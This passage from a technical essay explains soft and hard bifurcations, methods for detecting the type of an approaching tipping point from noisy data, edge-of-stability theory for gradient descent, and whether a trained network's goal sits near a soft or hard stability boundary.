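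Noise that pushes a system out of its target state will rarely bring it back. For example, with an added −x⁵ term and m = 0.1, the earlier equation has a distant stable state at 0.942. The barrier to leaving the target is 0.0027 high, and the barrier to returning is 0.0387. With σ = 0.03, the mean time to leave is about 10,000 units, while the mean time to return is about 10³⁸.

In the soft case, the valley V(x) = mx²/2 + x⁴/4 rises without limit on both sides, so there is no rim to cross and noise only widens the fluctuations. The linear formula predicts an infinite variance at the boundary, but the cubic term keeps the standard deviation at 0.069 for σ = 0.01. Just past the boundary, the two new branches are still close together and noise can carry the state back and forth between them, so an observer may be unable to say exactly when a soft loss happened.

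The recovery rate is thus a poor guide to the danger of a jump. *Nonlinear softening as a predictive precursor to climate tipping* (2011) makes this point about climate records. Even a perfect estimate of the recovery rate does not determine the probability of tipping, which also depends on the noise level and the leading nonlinear coefficient, quadratic for the folds the study considers. The study found no clear trend in its measures of nonlinearity as tipping approached, and recommends averaging them over the whole record. In a record of the end of the Younger Dryas, a cold period about 12,000 years ago, it found no evidence of a strong quadratic term.

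### Measuring the cubic term

Sanders and colleagues tried to estimate the type of an approaching pitchfork directly from noisy readings. Their method computes the rate of change between successive readings, then fits μ̂x + ŝx³ to these rates by least squares. The linear coefficient μ̂ estimates how close the boundary is. A positive ŝ suggests a hard loss and a negative ŝ a soft one.

They tested the method on simulated data. To cover all noise strengths, they measured distance in units of σ√|α| and time in units of 1/(σ√|α|), where α is the cubic coefficient. This is equivalent to setting σ = 1 and s = ±1, so the escape times above apply directly. They used 50 distances between 0.1 and 100 and 12 record lengths between 1 and 5,000, and simulated 100 runs of each type for every combination they analysed.

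The method's score is its AUC, the area under a curve that plots the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false ones. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen hard run has a higher ŝ than a randomly chosen soft run. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means some threshold separates the two types completely.

With the longest records, the AUC was close to 1 at a distance of about 10. Noise-induced tipping became very probable only at about 3.5, where too few hard runs lasted the whole record. The formula gives a mean escape time of about 290 at that distance, far shorter than the 5,000 units required. The method can therefore identify a hard boundary over a range of distances well before noise is likely to push the system out.

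Shorter records narrow this range. With 100 to 500 units of data, the AUC approached 1 only close to the distance at which tipping became frequent. Records of 10 to 50 units gave weaker results, and with shorter records the AUC stayed below about 0.7 at most distances. With a single unit of data, it fell to about 0.42 at distances below 1, which is worse than guessing. In these very short records, ŝ was strongly negative for both types, so classifying by its sign would have labeled nearly every boundary soft.

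A simple calculation explains these results. Well away from the boundary, the fluctuations are nearly normal with variance 1/(2m). The standard error of ŝ for a record of length T is then about

2√(m³/(3T)).

The record length needed for a given precision therefore grows as the cube of the distance. The table lists the mean escape time from the formula and the record length at which the standard error is 0.5. At that length, the true values −1 and +1 are four standard errors apart.

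| Distance | Record needed | Mean escape time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,300 | 10²¹ |
| 6 | 1,200 | 24 million |
| 5 | 670 | 120,000 |
| 4 | 340 | 1,700 |
| 3 | 140 | 67 |

The required record gets shorter as a system nears the boundary, but below a distance of about 4 the escape time shrinks much faster. About 80% of hard systems would stay in the target state long enough to provide the required record at a distance of 4, but only about 12% would at a distance of 3.

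Stronger noise drives the state further from its target, where the cubic term matters more. This makes the term easier to measure but also makes an early jump more likely. Waiting until the system is closer to the boundary has the same two effects. Only a longer record improves the estimate without increasing the risk at any given moment.

The reported AUC of about 0.6 for the longest records at a distance of 100 is probably too high. The simulation used a time step of 0.01, which equals the system's recovery time at that distance. Each step therefore erased the previous deviation completely, and the fluctuations had twice the correct variance. With the correct variance, the standard error above implies an AUC of about 0.53. At a distance of 10, the variance is only 5% too large, so the effect is small.

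### Using a whole field of readings

Many systems vary in space as well as time. Sanders and colleagues also tested the method on the Swift–Hohenberg equation, originally a model of convection in a heated fluid. In scaled form, with ∂² for the second derivative in space, it is

∂u/∂t = μu − γ(1 + ∂²)²u + su³ + noise.

When μ passes zero, a pattern of regular waves replaces the uniform state u = 0. The pattern grows gradually from zero if s is negative and appears abruptly if s is positive. The γ term damps waves of other lengths, more strongly as γ increases.

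Each reading now covered 100 points along a line, and the longest record was 20 units. Records could be far shorter than in the single-variable model and still give high AUCs. The reason is clearest at γ = 0, where the points do not interact, so a record of length 2 amounts to 100 separate records with a combined length of 200. When the points do interact, neighbouring readings are partly redundant and the gain is smaller. In runs with records of length 2, the AUC generally fell as γ rose from 0 to 50.

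Even with many points monitored, the system can escape before the measurement is complete, because a large enough fluctuation anywhere along the line can start the jump. With records of 2 and 5 units, the risk of escape became too high farther from the boundary in the spatial system than in the single-variable one. Increasing γ reduced the fluctuations and let the system stay in its target state closer to the boundary, but it also made the two types harder to tell apart.

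### From simulated to real records

These tests were easier than a real application because the fitted equation had the same form as the one that produced the data, and the target was known to be exactly at zero. A real system may have a quadratic term, and an error in locating the target creates one even in a symmetric system. Leaving that term out of the fit can distort the cubic coefficient. Sanders and colleagues acknowledge that real data may need a larger set of candidate terms, and the record must then be long enough to estimate each one.

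The simulations also kept the distance to the boundary constant, but warning signs are needed when that distance is shrinking. At a speed of 0.001, a system that starts at a distance of 10 would be at 5 by the end of a 5,000-unit record. The method assumes that conditions barely change during the record, so it suits only much slower approaches. The record also has to be very long compared with the system's recovery time. At a distance of 10, a disturbance shrinks to 37% of its size in 0.1 units, so the record lasts 50,000 recovery times. This is 14 hours if the recovery time is one second and 137 years if it is one day.

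Sanders and colleagues left out runs that escaped before the end of the record. They kept a setting if at least 10% of an initial batch of 100 runs survived, then collected 100 surviving runs from a larger pool. This is reasonable for judging what can be learned from a record, since a forecast is no use once a system has jumped. But it means the AUC does not measure how often a warning would come in time. A setting could have an AUC of 1 even if nine out of ten hard systems jumped before the record was complete.

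The omission may also bias ŝ. The surviving hard runs are those whose large excursions happened to turn back, which makes the system look more stable than it is. This could partly explain why the shortest records did worse than guessing.

A high AUC also does not determine where to set the threshold. Sanders and colleagues did not fix a threshold, and they note that the best one may differ from zero. In a simulation, researchers can find the best threshold by comparing many runs of known type. Someone watching a single power grid or ice sheet has no such runs to compare, and would have to rely on the sign of ŝ or on simulations of a similar system.

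### Other ways to predict the type

Other recent methods predict the type of an approaching bifurcation but sort bifurcations differently. *Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points* (2026) uses reservoir computing, a form of neural network that learns a system's dynamics from data, and tracks the dominant eigenvalue of the learned system. In tests on fold, period-doubling, pitchfork and Hopf bifurcations, the eigenvalue distinguished the Hopf case because it is complex there. It followed the same pattern for the fold and the pitchfork, approaching 1 with no imaginary part in discrete-time systems.

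Unlike the cubic fit, this method does not need the equation in advance. It can show whether a system is about to start oscillating, but not whether the oscillation will start small or large, because an eigenvalue is a linear quantity. Determining that would also require extracting the nonlinear terms from the trained network.

Classifiers learn from simulated records with known outcomes. *Deep Learning for Disease Outbreak Prediction* (2025) trains one to forecast transcritical bifurcations, such as the start of an outbreak. It builds on a classifier by Bury and colleagues that distinguishes four classes: fold, Hopf, transcritical and no bifurcation. The fold class identifies one kind of hard loss, but the Hopf class does not distinguish soft loss from hard loss.

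Du Plessis and colleagues report that such classifiers can warn earlier and with fewer errors than critical slowing down on data similar to their training data. They are prone to false alarms on other data. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) addresses this weakness with a network that adapts to new examples without retraining. Du Plessis and colleagues describe this approach as reasonably successful at generalizing from tipping caused by bifurcations to tipping caused by noise or rapid change.

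A classifier trained on soft and hard examples could not do much better than the cubic fit on the same long record of the noisy pitchfork. The least-squares fit is also the maximum-likelihood fit for this equation, so it already uses nearly all the information in the record about s. A classifier might do better on short records, where the fit is biased, or on systems whose equation is unknown.

*Topological Detection of Hopf Bifurcations via Persistent Homology* (2026) looks for the loop that an oscillation traces in recorded data. Its main theorem covers only supercritical bifurcations, because the cycle at a subcritical one is unstable and the system never settles on it in ordinary recordings. The method can therefore detect a small stable oscillation once the system has crossed the boundary, but it cannot use the unstable cycle to warn of a hard loss.

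*System Identification near a Hopf Bifurcation via the Noise-Induced Dynamics* (2021) is closer to the approach of Sanders and colleagues. It uses noisy measurements from before the oscillation starts to predict where the boundary lies and whether the bifurcation is supercritical or subcritical. As in the cubic fit, this is possible because noise drives the system far enough from rest for the nonlinear terms to have a measurable effect.

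## Gradient descent, where the type of boundary can be calculated

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a *loss* that measures its errors on training data. *Gradient descent*, which the square-root program uses, moves the weights down the slope of the loss in steps equal to the slope times a *learning rate* η. Here the target state is a minimum of the loss, and the parameter is the learning rate. If the learning rate is too large, the minimum becomes unstable, and a short formula shows whether this change is soft or hard.

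### Overshooting the minimum

With a single weight, let u be its distance from the minimum. Close to the minimum, the slope of the loss L is approximately λu, where λ is the second derivative L″. This curvature is known as the *sharpness*. One step therefore turns u into

(1 − ηλ)u.

The factor 1 − ηλ is the *multiplier*. In a system that moves in steps, a small disturbance dies out if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which here means that ηλ is below 2. Each step halves the distance to the minimum at both ηλ = 0.5 and ηλ = 1.5, but at 1.5 it lands on the other side. At ηλ = 2, the multiplier is −1 and the weight jumps back and forth between u and −u, while above 2 each overshoot is larger than the last.

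The instability comes entirely from the finite size of the steps. In the continuous version, du/dt = −λu, a minimum with positive curvature is always stable. A bifurcation at a multiplier of −1 is called a *flip* or period-doubling bifurcation, like the one in the population model at r = 3.

### The criterion in one dimension

The multiplier shows where the boundary is but not its type, which again depends on higher-order terms. Write a, b and c for the second, third and fourth derivatives of the loss at the minimum. At distance u, the slope is au + bu²/2 + cu³/6. At the threshold, η = 2/a, one step turns u into

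−u − (b/a)u² − (c/3a)u³.

This lands on the other side, so the useful comparison is between u and its value two steps later. Applying the step again and dropping everything beyond u³ gives

u − (2/3a²)(3b² − ac)u³.

The u² terms of the two steps cancel. If 3b² is greater than ac, the oscillation shrinks at the threshold and the loss of stability is soft. If 3b² is smaller, the oscillation grows and the loss is hard. In the usual notation, the loss is soft if

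3(L‴)² > L″L⁗.

In *Product-Stability*, Gan (2026) calls the difference 3(L‴)² − L″L⁗ *product-stability* and traces its use to earlier work by Chen and Bruna.

A negative fourth derivative favours a soft loss because the curvature then falls on both sides of the minimum. As the oscillation widens, it reaches regions of lower curvature and the overshoot stops growing. A third derivative of either sign also favours a soft loss, because it makes the curvature lower on one side of the minimum and the centre of the oscillation shifts towards that side.

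Slightly past a soft threshold, the weight settles into a two-cycle at a distance from the minimum of about

L″ √(3(ηL″ − 2) / (3(L‴)² − L″L⁗)).

At a hard boundary, the numerator and the denominator are both negative slightly below the threshold, and the same formula gives the position of an unstable two-cycle there.

### Three losses

| Loss | L″ | L‴ | L⁗ | 3(L‴)² − L″L⁗ | Threshold η | Type |
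|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x²/2 + x⁴/4 | 1 | 0 | 6 | −6 | 2 | hard |
| 1 − cos x | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 | soft |
| (u² − 1)²/4 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 96 | 1 | soft |

The first loss has one minimum, at zero, and slopes down towards it from everywhere. With learning rate η, a step turns x into (1 − η)x − ηx³, so an unstable two-cycle at ±√((2 − η)/η) bounds the minimum's basin of attraction. At a learning rate of 1.9, the two-cycle is at ±0.23. An oscillation that starts from 0.2 dies out, while one that starts from 0.25 grows slowly at first, then passes 1 in size on the twelfth step and 1,000 on the fourteenth. At a learning rate of 1.99, the edge of the basin is at ±0.07, and above 2 every nonzero start diverges.

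This hard loss has no distant state to jump to, but it has a version of hysteresis. A weight that has reached 5 returns to the minimum only if the learning rate drops below 0.077, because the basin does not reach 5 at higher rates.

For the loss 1 − cos x, each step replaces x with x − η sin x. At a learning rate of 2.01 the weight alternates between about 0.17 and −0.17, and at 2.1 between about 0.54 and −0.54. This two-cycle stays stable up to a learning rate of π, where the weight alternates between π/2 and −π/2. Lowering the learning rate below 2 returns the weight to the minimum. *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* (2022) proves more generally that if the loss grows more slowly than a quadratic, gradient descent with too large a learning rate oscillates instead of blowing up. With many weights, the motion can be chaotic.

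The third loss, a double well with minima at u = 1 and u = −1, has a positive fourth derivative, like the first. Its loss of stability is soft only because the third derivative is large enough. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, solves this case exactly. Past the threshold at η = 1, the two-cycle around the right-hand minimum lies at

u = ½(√(1 + 3/η) ± √(1 − 1/η)).

At a learning rate of 1.1, the weight alternates between 0.81 and 1.12. The curvature is 0.99 at the first point, below the critical value 2/η = 1.82, and 2.74 at the second, above it.

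The two-cycle is stable up to η = √5 − 1, about 1.24. Further period doublings lead to chaos beyond about 1.30. The weight stays on its own side of zero up to about 1.60. Beyond that it can cross into the other well, and beyond 2 it escapes to infinity from almost every starting point. So although the boundary at η = 1 is soft, much larger learning rates can still drive the weight far from the target.

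The square-root program from the first section runs gradient descent on a rescaled version of this double well. Its target loses stability softly at a step size of 0.125, which is 125 times the step size in Flint's code.

### Softening the boundary through the optimizer

As in bifurcation control, a cubic correction can soften this boundary without moving it. In the first example, dividing each step by 1 + kg² is enough, where g is the slope of the loss and k is greater than 1.

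*Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (Itin, 2026) studies rules of this kind, including the VRAdam optimizer's rule, which shrinks the step when the weights are moving fast. On a purely quadratic loss, ordinary gradient descent diverges past the threshold learning rate. VRAdam's rule instead produces a stable two-cycle, which loses stability at twice that rate. Some of the other rules keep the two-cycle stable at every learning rate. Even when the two-cycle is stable, training with *momentum*, where each step also carries over part of earlier ones, can end up in a longer cycle or in chaos.

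### Many weights

A real network has many weights, and its sharpness is the largest curvature in any direction. This is the largest eigenvalue of the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives. The first instability appears along the corresponding eigenvector, v. Mulayoff and Stich (2026) show in *On the Stability of Nonlinear Dynamics in GD and SGD* that applying the one-dimensional criterion along v, as Chen and Bruna had suggested, can give the wrong type of bifurcation.

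Their theorem assumes that the loss is four times differentiable at the minimum, that every eigenvalue of the Hessian is positive, and that only one direction has the largest curvature. The loss of stability is then soft if and only if

3 Σᵢ (D³L[v, v, vᵢ])² / λᵢ > D⁴L[v, v, v, v].

The sum runs over all eigenvectors vᵢ of the Hessian, with eigenvalues λᵢ. D³L[v, v, vᵢ] is the rate at which the curvature along v changes as the weights move along vᵢ. The right-hand side is the fourth derivative along v. The one-dimensional criterion keeps only the term in which vᵢ is v. No term in the sum is negative, so including the other directions can change that criterion's result from hard to soft but cannot change it from soft to hard.

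Mulayoff and Stich illustrate this with the loss

x₁²/2 + x₂²/10 + βx₁²x₂ + x₁⁴/10.

The sharpest direction is x₁, and the threshold is η = 2. Along x₁ alone, the third derivative is zero and the fourth is positive, so the one-dimensional criterion gives a hard loss for every β. The full criterion for a soft loss is 60β² > 2.4, or |β| > 0.2. The simulations switch from divergence to a stable two-cycle as |β| rises above 0.2.

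The difference comes from the second weight. While x₁ alternates between r and −r, its square is constant, so the coupling term pushes x₂ in one direction until x₂ settles at −5βr². There the coupling reduces the curvature along x₁ by 10β²r², while the quartic term raises the effective curvature by 0.4r². The reduction is larger than the increase if β² exceeds 0.04. At β = 0.5 and a learning rate of 2.1, x₁ alternates between 0.15 and −0.15 while x₂ stays at −0.057.

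The coefficient in this theorem uses the opposite sign convention to the Hopf coefficient in earlier sections. Mulayoff and Stich write the motion at the threshold as ξ → −ξ + C₀ξ³, so a positive C₀ reduces the overshoot and makes the bifurcation supercritical. Gan uses the same convention.

### When each step uses only part of the data

In practice, each step usually uses a small random *batch* of the training data, so the loss changes from step to step. Mulayoff and Stich prove that if gradient descent is unstable on even one batch, the expected distance from the minimum can diverge. In their example, the loss at each step is either x²/2 + x⁴/4 or ax²/2, with equal probability, where a is between 0 and 1. For a = 0.5, the usual linear calculation gives a learning-rate threshold of 2.4, but the expected distance goes to infinity at any learning rate above 2.

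A typical run can converge even when the expectation is infinite. At a learning rate of 2.1, a step on the first loss increases a small distance from the minimum by 10%, while a step on the second reduces it by 95%. A run that starts at 0.1 escapes only if the first loss is sampled about a dozen times in a row, so nearly every run converges. The rare runs that escape dominate the average because each step roughly cubes the distance when it is large. The theorem shows that a hard boundary in one batch creates a small risk of a very large failure. Mulayoff and Stich also prove that the expectation does not diverge close to the minimum if the learning rate is below the threshold of every batch.

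### A continuous set of minima

The theorem for isolated minima does not cover most large networks. They typically have more weights than the training data can determine, so their minima form continuous curves or surfaces. The loss has zero curvature along these sets, which violates the theorem's assumption that every eigenvalue of the Hessian is positive.

Gan (2026) extends the analysis to this case in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, assuming that each minimum in the set has a single sharpest direction and that the curvature is zero only along the set. The coefficient has the same form as before, with the sum restricted to directions that leave the set.

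The new effect is a drift along the set of minima. Let τ be the position along a curve of minima, λ(τ) the sharpness there, and p the displacement in the sharpest direction. Near the curve, the loss is approximately λ(τ)p²/2. Whenever p is not zero, moving towards lower sharpness reduces the loss, so each step changes τ by about −ηp²λ′(τ)/2. This change does not depend on the sign of p, so the small movements along the curve add up while the oscillation in p averages out.

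The same mechanism shifts x₂ in the two-weight example, where the x₂² term stops the shift at −5βr². Without such a term, the weights keep drifting until the sharpness falls below 2/η, and then the oscillation dies out.

Gan's theorem concerns a minimum where the coefficient is positive and the sharpness changes along the set. If the learning rate is exactly 2/λ for that minimum, gradient descent from any nearby start converges to a minimum in the set, which is close to the original but may not be the same one. The theorem can apply to a range of learning rates because the sharpness, and therefore the threshold 2/λ, varies along the set.

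The earlier *Product-Stability* paper makes the end point precise for two weights x and y whose product is the network's output, with loss f(xy). If f is product-stable and the initial sharpness is slightly above 2/η, the final sharpness is about

2/η − 3(f″)⁴η / (3(f‴)² − f″f⁗).

For example, binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no questions, has f″ = 1/4, f‴ = 0 and f⁗ = −1/8 when the label gives each answer a probability of one half. At a learning rate of 0.05, the threshold is 40, and training ends at a sharpness of about 39.98. Gan proves that binary cross-entropy is product-stable everywhere. The plain squared loss has a product-stability of zero, so this theorem does not apply to it.

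If gradient descent cannot reach a flatter minimum, the oscillation can persist. *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size* (2026) proves that, near a manifold of flat minima, gradient descent slightly above the threshold converges to a two-cycle whose size is proportional to √(ηλ − 2).

### What measurements on networks show

The boundary matters in practice because training often moves towards it. In many experiments that use a fixed learning rate and all the data at every step, the sharpness rises to about 2/η and then hovers there. The loss fluctuates but keeps falling over longer periods. Researchers call this regime the *edge of stability*. Momentum raises the threshold, to ηλ = 38 at a common setting of 0.9.

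Hovering near the threshold is indirect evidence that the boundary is soft, since a hard one would make the weights leave the neighbourhood. The evidence is not conclusive, because a network can also leave a sharp region abruptly and settle in a flatter one. A slow rise in sharpness can make a soft loss of stability look abrupt, as in other delayed bifurcations. Itin calculates that with momentum of 0.9 and no noise, a slow rise starting at half the threshold takes the system 8% past the threshold before the oscillation regains its initial size.

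Gan states that minima of practical models appear to have a positive coefficient. The direct measurement behind this is in *Product-Stability*, where Gan trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 images from two classes of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, at learning rates of 0.05 and 0.02. In both runs, the sharpness rose to the threshold (40 and 100 respectively) and oscillated around it. The coefficient was large and positive during this phase.

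The sample is small, and Gan evaluated the formula during training, before the weights had reached a minimum of the loss, although the formula applies at a minimum. Some curvatures can be negative at such points. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) notes that a direction of negative curvature is unstable at every positive learning rate, so exceeding the 2/η threshold is then not the only source of instability.

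The assumption of a single sharpest direction may also fail. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) reports several eigenvalues 5% to 14% above 2/η at the same time in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. Gan's code uses 30 rounds of power iteration, a common way to find the largest eigenvalue. Farid warns that this method can underestimate that eigenvalue when others are close to it.

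Nobody has derived the positive sign from first principles for practical networks. There are proofs for simple models, including one in *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) that the bifurcation is supercritical in two-layer linear networks. One possible reason for the positive sign is that each term in the sum in Mulayoff and Stich's formula is divided by a curvature, so nearly flat directions can contribute large positive amounts, and large networks have many such directions. This makes a soft loss plausible but does not prove it, because the fourth derivative could also be large.

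Even a proof would show only whether the weights stay near a minimum of the training loss. Two networks with the same training loss can behave differently on new inputs, and drift along a set of minima can turn one into the other. A network whose weights stay at a minimum may still pursue a goal that its developers did not intend, because the training loss measures only its outputs on the training data.

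## Which kind of boundary a trained system's goal sits near

Developers choose the learning rate and rarely change it by accident, so a trained system is more likely to lose its goal because of a change in something else, such as the data in a later round of training, the strength of a penalty, an instruction or the environment. Nobody has a general formula for whether these boundaries are soft or hard. One argument is that they should typically be hard, because a minimum typically disappears in a fold, but it rests on assumptions that large networks partly violate. Experiments on small networks have found hard boundaries. Experiments on language models have so far found steep curves and effects of training history, but have not demonstrated a bifurcation.

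### State, clock, parameter and measure

We can say which kind of boundary a trained system's goal sits near only after choosing a state, a clock that counts the state's changes, a parameter to vary and a measure of the goal. Farid describes a language model as three nested dynamical systems, each with its own clock. An agent that uses tools adds a fourth clock, which counts the agent's actions.

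| Clock | State | Examples of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | internal vectors for the tokens (pieces of text) | weights, input text |
| Training steps | weights | learning rate, penalty, mix of data |
| Generated tokens | text so far | weights, sampling temperature |
| An agent's actions | text, stored memory, environment | weights, instructions |

The weights are the state during training and a parameter during generation, so a claim that a model "has two stable states" means little unless it specifies which process it describes. Farid also notes where the dynamical-systems vocabulary fits badly. A model has between 6 and about 100 layers, too few for the idea of an attractor to apply strictly. Generated text only gets longer, so the state never repeats exactly, even when the model keeps repeating the same sentence.

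Farid calls a sudden rise in the training loss a bifurcation only if one can show that a parameter crosses a stability threshold. Many plots of sudden change in neural networks don't show this because their horizontal axis is training time. For example, if dx/dt = x − x³ and x starts at 0.000001, x stays below 0.1 for 11.5 units of time and passes 0.9 about three units later. This apparent transition occurs without any change in the equation, because x started near the unstable equilibrium at x = 0.

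A plateau followed by a jump can also come from the "ghost" of a fold, where the state slows down near the place the equilibrium used to be, as in the earlier example of a fold on a circle. In this case, a parameter crossed a threshold before the plateau began. Noise that eventually pushes the state out of a basin produces the same kind of curve without any parameter crossing a threshold.

The way alignment is measured can also make its decline look steep. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) measures alignment as the probability that a model's answer belongs to a set of acceptable answers. Suppose a model chooses between one acceptable and one unacceptable answer, and training lowers the log-odds of the acceptable one at a steady rate. As its probability falls from 99% to 1%, the drop from 75% to 25% takes only 24% of the time. The paper's general formula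 produces the same effect, because the change is proportional to the probability of an acceptable answer times the probability of an unacceptable one.

Conversely, the state can jump while the goal stays the same. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, gives different weights that compute the same function. A jump between two such sets of weights would be a hard loss of the old state but would not change the network's behaviour.

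### The argument from genericity

A feature of a system is *generic* if small changes to the equations do not remove it. The argument treats training as a smooth, continuous flow down the slope of the loss,

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ, μ),

where θ stands for all the weights and μ for a slowly changing condition, such as the share of new data. The Jacobian of this flow is minus the Hessian. The Hessian is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real. A Hopf bifurcation needs a complex pair and therefore cannot occur.

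Suppose also that the target is an isolated minimum with positive curvature in every direction. It can lose stability only when the curvature in some direction reaches zero. Without symmetry or some other special structure, the minimum then disappears in a fold, which is a hard loss. The boundary nearest to a trained system's goal should therefore typically be hard.

The argument does not show that there is a boundary to cross. Let a share p of the training data pull a weight towards 1 and the rest pull it towards 0, with loss

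(1 − p)x²/2 + p(x − 1)²/2.

The minimum is at x = p, so as p rises from 0 to 1, the weight moves from the old goal to the new one without a bifurcation. But under the loss x⁴/4 − x²/2 − px, a ridge separates two minima, and the old one disappears in a fold at p = 0.385. Whether such a ridge separates two goals of a real network is an empirical question.

### Symmetry

Neural networks have many symmetries. For example, swapping two hidden units with identical weights changes nothing, so the loss is an even function of the difference between their weights. That difference can start to grow only through a pitchfork bifurcation, which may be soft or hard.

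A symmetry matters only if the target state itself is symmetric, as a simple network shows. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, study *linear* networks, whose layers only multiply and add. Once the layers share the work equally, each feature of the data has its own equation. With n layers of weight w, a feature of strength c and a penalty β on squared weights, the loss for one feature is

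(wⁿ − c)²/2 + nβw²/2.

With two layers, the learned state is at w² = c − β. As β rises to c, it shrinks smoothly to w = 0. This is a supercritical pitchfork approached from the side with two branches, and the loss of the feature is soft.

Adding a third layer to a two-layer network changes the type of boundary. With three layers, the learned state must satisfy β = cw − w⁴, which has no solution once β exceeds 3(c/4)^(4/3) (0.351 for c = 0.8). The learned feature still has a quarter of its full strength at that threshold, and beyond it the feature collapses to zero. The state w = 0 is stable at every positive β, so without noise, lowering the penalty again does not bring the feature back. With four layers, changing w to −w is again a symmetry of the loss, but the learned state is not at the symmetric point and still disappears in a fold.

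### Finite steps, flat directions and feedback

With finite steps, a minimum can also be lost when the learning rate crosses the boundary described in the previous section. The few available measurements suggest that this loss is soft. The same minimum could therefore have a soft loss if the learning rate rises and a hard loss if the data change.

Adding momentum does not make a Hopf bifurcation possible again. With momentum m, each direction has two multipliers whose product is m, so a complex pair has magnitude √m. At the common setting of m = 0.9, the magnitude is about 0.95, below the value of 1 at which a Hopf bifurcation would occur. The calculation does not cover Adam, a widely used optimizer that also rescales its steps using past slopes.

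The assumption of an isolated minimum is more doubtful, because the minima of large networks typically form continuous sets. Suppose the loss is y²/2, so any value of x is equally good, and new data add a weak term ε(x − 1)²/2. If x starts at 0, it covers 63% of the distance to 1 in a time of 1/ε, and it eventually approaches 1 however small ε is. If the new data are removed, x stays where it is.

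This change is gradual but can be large, and restoring the old conditions does not undo it. It is neither soft nor hard loss, because nothing held x in place beforehand. If the goal depends on x, a network can lose the goal by drifting, without crossing a stability boundary. With a penalty δx²/2, the state would settle at ε/(ε + δ), which prevents most of the drift only if δ is much larger than ε.

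The last assumption is that the dynamics follow a slope at all. An agent that acts on an environment which reacts to it need not satisfy this. Let x be a deviation in an agent's behaviour and y the correction that it provokes:

dx/dt = μx − 2y, dy/dt = 2x − y.

The deviation increases the correction, and the correction reduces the deviation. In a gradient flow, the two effects would have to be equal and have the same sign. Here the eigenvalues at μ = 1 are ±i√3, so the system loses the target by oscillating. Adding −x³ to the first equation makes this loss soft, and adding +x³ makes it hard.

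Farid mentions a real case of such feedback, in which models are trained on text that models have generated. Feedback permits a Hopf bifurcation but does not guarantee one. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) describes a model in which people's use of AI and their skills affect each other. The model has two folds, and the population jumps between low and high adoption.

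### Hard losses in small networks

Ersoy and Wiesner tested the three-layer case with a network of 170 weights and two features, with strengths 0.9 and 0.8. They changed the penalty in small steps and trained to convergence at each step. The test error changed sharply at β = 0.36 and β = 0.42, close to the formula's values of 0.35 and 0.41. Their appendices are inconsistent about whether β rose or fell, but only a rising sweep fits the equation, since an unlearned feature stays unlearned as β falls. This is a hard loss by Farid's standard, with a known parameter crossing a calculated threshold. However, the network loses a learned feature, which is much simpler than a goal.

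They also propose an explanation of *grokking*, in which a network performs poorly on new data for a long time and then suddenly improves. They trained the network with a penalty just above the lower threshold, so that it lost the weaker feature, and then continued training at β = 0.32. It recovered the feature after about 5,500 passes through the data, compared with about 10 from a random start. At five learning rates, the logarithm of the waiting time was nearly linear in the batch size divided by the learning rate (R² = 0.991). Kramers' formula predicts this if the noise comes from the random choice of batches. The penalty stays fixed during the wait, so the escape is neither a soft nor a hard loss.

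The calculated energies fit this account less well. With the penalty that gives the correct thresholds, the state without the weaker feature has the lower total loss whenever β is above 0.295. At β = 0.32, the barrier to learning the feature is 0.028 (Ersoy and Wiesner give 0.003), and the barrier to losing it is 0.009. Noise of constant strength should therefore remove the feature more easily than it restores it.

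A second clear case comes from a different kind of network, one whose memories are attractors. When its neurons start in a distorted version of a stored pattern, their activity moves to the attractor for that pattern. In *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*, Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025) presented six random patterns in turn to such a network of 81 neurons, while a *Hebbian* rule strengthened the connections between neurons with similar activity.

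To find bifurcations, they froze the 3,240 weights at successive moments of training and analysed how the neurons behaved with those weights. Training time can serve as a parameter because each moment of training gives one fixed set of weights, and the state is the neurons' activity, which has its own time variable.

The eigenvalues were all real, so no memory could be lost through oscillation. At time 6.5, the resting state with zero activity became unstable in a pitchfork bifurcation and two attractors appeared. Most later attractors appeared in folds. Between times 508.9 and 509.0, two attractors each merged with a saddle and disappeared. This was a hard loss, although the weights changed continuously. The network is symmetric under reversing the sign of every neuron's activity, but the attractors were away from the symmetric point, so the symmetry only made the folds occur in pairs.

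A version with three neurons lost its attractors softly instead. It gained two in a pitchfork at about time 48, and both shrank back into the resting state at about time 52. The contrast fits the genericity argument, since this network could undergo only the symmetric bifurcation. However, neither version was trained by gradient descent, so these results do not show what happens to the minima of a training loss.

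### Abrupt changes during training

Larger networks also change abruptly as they learn, but most of the published evidence is of the kind that Farid's rule excludes. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. Hong and Hong tracked word length, the number of correctly spelled words and other statistics of its output. Several of these changed together at one point in training, as the output went from fragments to coherent words, while the loss curve showed nothing unusual. This result shows a steep change over training time, but it does not identify a parameter or an attractor that lost stability.

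Liu and Wang (2025) report a possible soft counterpart in *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*. They trained a three-layer network to recognize handwritten digits and measured correlations between its neurons. The correlations changed sharply during the first 100 of about 200,000 training steps, and a connected group spanning much of the network formed. Liu and Wang classify this as a continuous transition without a barrier. Their evidence includes how the peak grows with network size, not only the shape of one curve. But the result does not establish a soft loss, because the horizontal axis is again training time, the transition became weaker in larger models, and the process created a structure instead of destroying a target state.

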